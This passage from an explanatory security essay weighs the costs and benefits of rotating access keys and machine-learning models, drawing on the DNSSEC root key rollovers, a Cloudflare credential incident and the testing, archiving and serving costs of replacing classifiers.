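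Replacing thousands of credentials without missing any is difficult. An operator with 5,000 credentials and a 0.1% chance of missing each one has a 99.3% chance of missing at least one. Reducing that to 1% would require a chance of about two in a million for each credential, which is hard to achieve without software that finds and replaces the credentials.

Cloudflare's mistake also had a simple remedy. After a theft, the best credential to revoke first is one that seems unused. Revoking it will break nothing unless a program still depends on it, in which case the failure will show that the credential was in use.

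### The key at the root of the domain name system

The domain name system (DNS) translates names, such as those of websites, into IP addresses. Its security extensions, DNSSEC, add signatures that show whether anyone has altered an answer. Resolvers, the servers that look up addresses for users, check these signatures by following a chain of keys back to a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages that key.

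ICANN can't make a complete inventory of the resolvers that need a new root key, because other organisations run them. Some resolvers report which keys they trust, but the reports can be hard to interpret. ICANN postponed its first change of the key, planned for 11 October 2017, because of confusing signals in the root server system (ICANN, 2018).

ICANN made the change exactly a year later. Its *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption, far below the level at which ICANN would have gone back to the old key. APNIC Labs (2018) quotes ICANN as saying it had heard of only two internet providers with outages around that time and hadn't yet found the cause of either.

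The second change followed the same procedure as a change of API key, but far more slowly. These dates come from IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* and from slides published by DNS-OARC, an organisation for DNS operators. (IANA is the part of ICANN that looks after the key.)

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Generate the new key | 26 April 2024 |
| Publish it alongside the old one | 11 January 2025 |
| Resolvers that update automatically should trust it | 10 February 2025 |
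| Sign with the new key instead of the old one | 11 October 2026 |
| Revoke the old key | 11 January 2027 (planned) |
| Delete the old key | 29 April 2027 (planned) |

By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that sent reports had adopted the new key. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) relays ICANN's 15 October announcement that it had completed the switch as planned. ICANN was assessing reports that the change had affected some systems.

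Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two reports of failed lookups. A mail administrator said that DNSSEC-checking servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, so email was piling up. The owner of an ASUS router said that its software knew only the old key and that lookups failed with checking turned on. An owner in that position may well turn checking off to restore the connection, losing the protection it provides.

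These problems are small for a change that affects resolvers all over the world, probably in large part because of the long overlap. But key changes have been rarer than planned. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives the key's intended life as nominally five years, and both keys so far have served for about eight. Caution accounts for only one year of the delay. According to slides for NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, later delays were due to the pandemic, which stopped key holders from travelling, and to security hardware that reached the end of its life, which made ICANN abandon a key it had generated in 2023.

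### What it costs to change a model

A new API key needs almost no testing, because one random string is as good as another. A new model can make different mistakes from the old one even when their average accuracy is the same. Rotation is meant to change those mistakes, so the operator can't assume that an earlier test still applies.

Suppose the malware company wants to be 95% sure that a new model wrongly flags fewer than one innocent file in 10,000. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of no false alarms in n innocent files would be 0.9999ⁿ. This falls to 5% at about 30,000 files, so the company has to test that many innocent files without a false alarm. At 10 milliseconds a file, the test takes five minutes for one model and 50 minutes for a pool of ten. The company can run the test in advance only if it has already made the model.

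Testing against attackers takes longer still. Sitawarin and colleagues' attack on random transformations ran the model more than 10,000 times for each batch of images. A company that replaces its models every hour can't reasonably repeat such an attack on each one. It could test a sample and assume that other models made the same way behave similarly, but it might miss an unusually weak one.

Test files may also differ from what customers send, so companies often give a new model a small share of real traffic first. A service that receives 100 files a second and sends 1% of them to the new model needs more than eight hours to test it on 30,000 files. Hourly rotation would leave no time for a trial this long unless the company tested several future models at once.

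Customers will notice some changed verdicts even if the new model is just as accurate. Klein and Peters's retrained detectors each missed about 3.2% of malicious files, and any two shared about 46% of their errors. On those figures, each detector misses about 1.7% of malicious files that the other catches, so replacing one with the other changes the verdict on about 3.5% of malicious files. A file the service blocked on Monday might pass on Tuesday only because the model has changed.

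If a customer complains on Thursday about a verdict from Monday, the company needs to reproduce that verdict. It has to keep the old model and record which model answered, along with any scrambling key, random choice, prompt wording or sampling settings that affected the result. Ten CIFAR-10 models of the kind used in Morphence take up about 234 megabytes, so replacing them every hour would add about two terabytes to the archive each year. A language model with one terabyte of weights would add 52 terabytes a year if it changed weekly.

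The company could save only the training data and random settings and rebuild a model when someone asks about it. But parallel chips don't always do calculations in the same order, and the resulting rounding differences can produce a slightly different model. The archive also needs protection, because a thief who copied it could study the old models for weaknesses that the current one still has.

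Changing the model also discards saved work. Suppose 40% of the files customers submit are repeats, and the service returns a stored verdict for those. After a change, the stored verdicts belong to the old model, so the new model has to process every file instead of 60% of them. This raises the workload by two-thirds until the store fills up again.

Language model services save the intermediate calculations for the opening of a prompt, so that requests with the same opening don't repeat them. Each calculation depends on all the text before it, so a new random marker makes the saved calculations for everything after it unusable. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions followed by a 500-token recipe. With a random marker in the first line, the server processes all 10,500 tokens each time, 21 times as many as the recipe alone. The developer can avoid most of this extra processing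 by introducing the marker at the end of the instructions, just before the recipe.

Large models are also slow to load. Reading one terabyte from a local disk at ten gigabytes a second takes 100 seconds. A server that stops answering requests while it loads a model would be unavailable about 3% of the time if it loaded one every hour, and 11% if it loaded one every 15 minutes.

Spare servers avoid that interruption. Suppose the service needs 20 servers at all times. With 20 more, it can load the new model on the spare set and switch all its traffic at once, but it pays for twice as many accelerators (the chips that run the model). With only two spares, it can replace two servers at a time, which takes ten rounds of 100 seconds, or about 17 minutes. During that time, some customers get answers from the old model and some from the new one. With two spares, the service can't complete a change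 more often than about every 17 minutes, however quickly it can train models.

A smaller update, such as LoRA's added weights, would load faster because the server could keep the rest of the model in memory. But LoRA models with different keys often shared their weaknesses, so an attack that worked before a rotation could still work after it.

The operator should also keep the previous model ready in case the new one fails. Going back to it restores the errors that customers were used to, but any adversarial examples made for it will work again.

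### Scheduled changes and emergency changes

Rotating keys on a schedule protects against thefts that nobody notices. Microsoft had no reason to replace the key that Storm-0558 stole until someone spotted the forged tokens. A schedule could also have helped Cloudflare. The intruder first got into its internal systems 28 days after the Okta break-in. In that time, each of the four missed credentials would have had a 31% chance of being changed under 90-day rotation and a 93% chance under 30-day rotation. But a schedule that left out credentials thought to be unused would have missed all four.

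Scheduled changes also give staff practice while both keys still work. SANOG's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), a set of slides for South Asian network operators, says, "Planned maintenance is safer than emergency replacement".

Frequent changes create more chances for something to go wrong. If 1% of changes cause an outage, quarterly rotation will cause one about every 25 years, while daily rotation will cause between three and four a year. A simple model shows how to balance this risk against theft. Let c be the average cost of a change, including the risk of an outage, λ the average number of thefts per day, and d the damage a thief does per day. A stolen key lasts half a period on average, so with a change every T days, the average daily cost is

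c/T + λdT/2

The cost is lowest when T = √(2c/λd). If a change costs $500, a theft happens once in 1,000 days, and a thief does $10,000 of damage a day, the best period is ten days. If automation cuts the cost of a change to $5, the best period falls to one day. The model assumes that thefts are rare, that they go unnoticed, and that damage builds up steadily. The last assumption fails when a thief copies a database in an hour.

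When an operator replaces a stolen key, the overlap in step 3, when both keys work, gives the thief more time to use the old one. The operator should usually revoke the old key at once if the thief can do more damage in an hour than an interruption would.

Some systems can't change quickly even in an emergency. DNS resolvers that update automatically wait 30 days before they trust a new root key. Hackaday points out that the delay makes it hard to introduce a false key, because an attacker would have to keep control for over a month. But if someone stole the current key, those resolvers would also need a month to adopt a replacement that ICANN hadn't already published.

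The same is true of a keyed classifier that takes 15 hours to train, unless the company has a spare. Even with a spare, an emergency change of model needs a reliable trigger. If suspicious queries trigger the change, attackers can send them to use up the spare models or make the company pay for retraining. Sheriff and colleagues warned that rapid replacement can destroy the evidence of a break-in, so the operator should also copy the logs before replacing servers in an emergency.

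Most operators will need to change access keys automatically on a schedule and have a rehearsed way to revoke any key immediately. Changing models on a schedule is much harder to justify unless tests show that the change makes attacks fail.

### What to measure before adopting either

Some of these measurements need only server logs, while others need a trial change:

- When each credential was last used, and by which program. An operator who can't find this out isn't ready to automate revocation.
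- How long it takes to replace every copy of a key, including the longest time that any program keeps an old list of public keys.
- How many trial changes cause an outage, and how long it takes to undo one.
- The time from a simulated theft to its detection, and from detection until the server refuses the stolen key.
- The share of old adversarial examples that still fool a new model, and how long an attacker needs to make a new one, compared with the rotation period.
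- How often the old and new models disagree about ordinary files, as well as the accuracy of each.
- The time and number of chips needed to train, test and load a replacement, measured at the busiest time of day.
- Whether staff can reproduce a random selection of verdicts from several months ago, using only the records and models they have kept.
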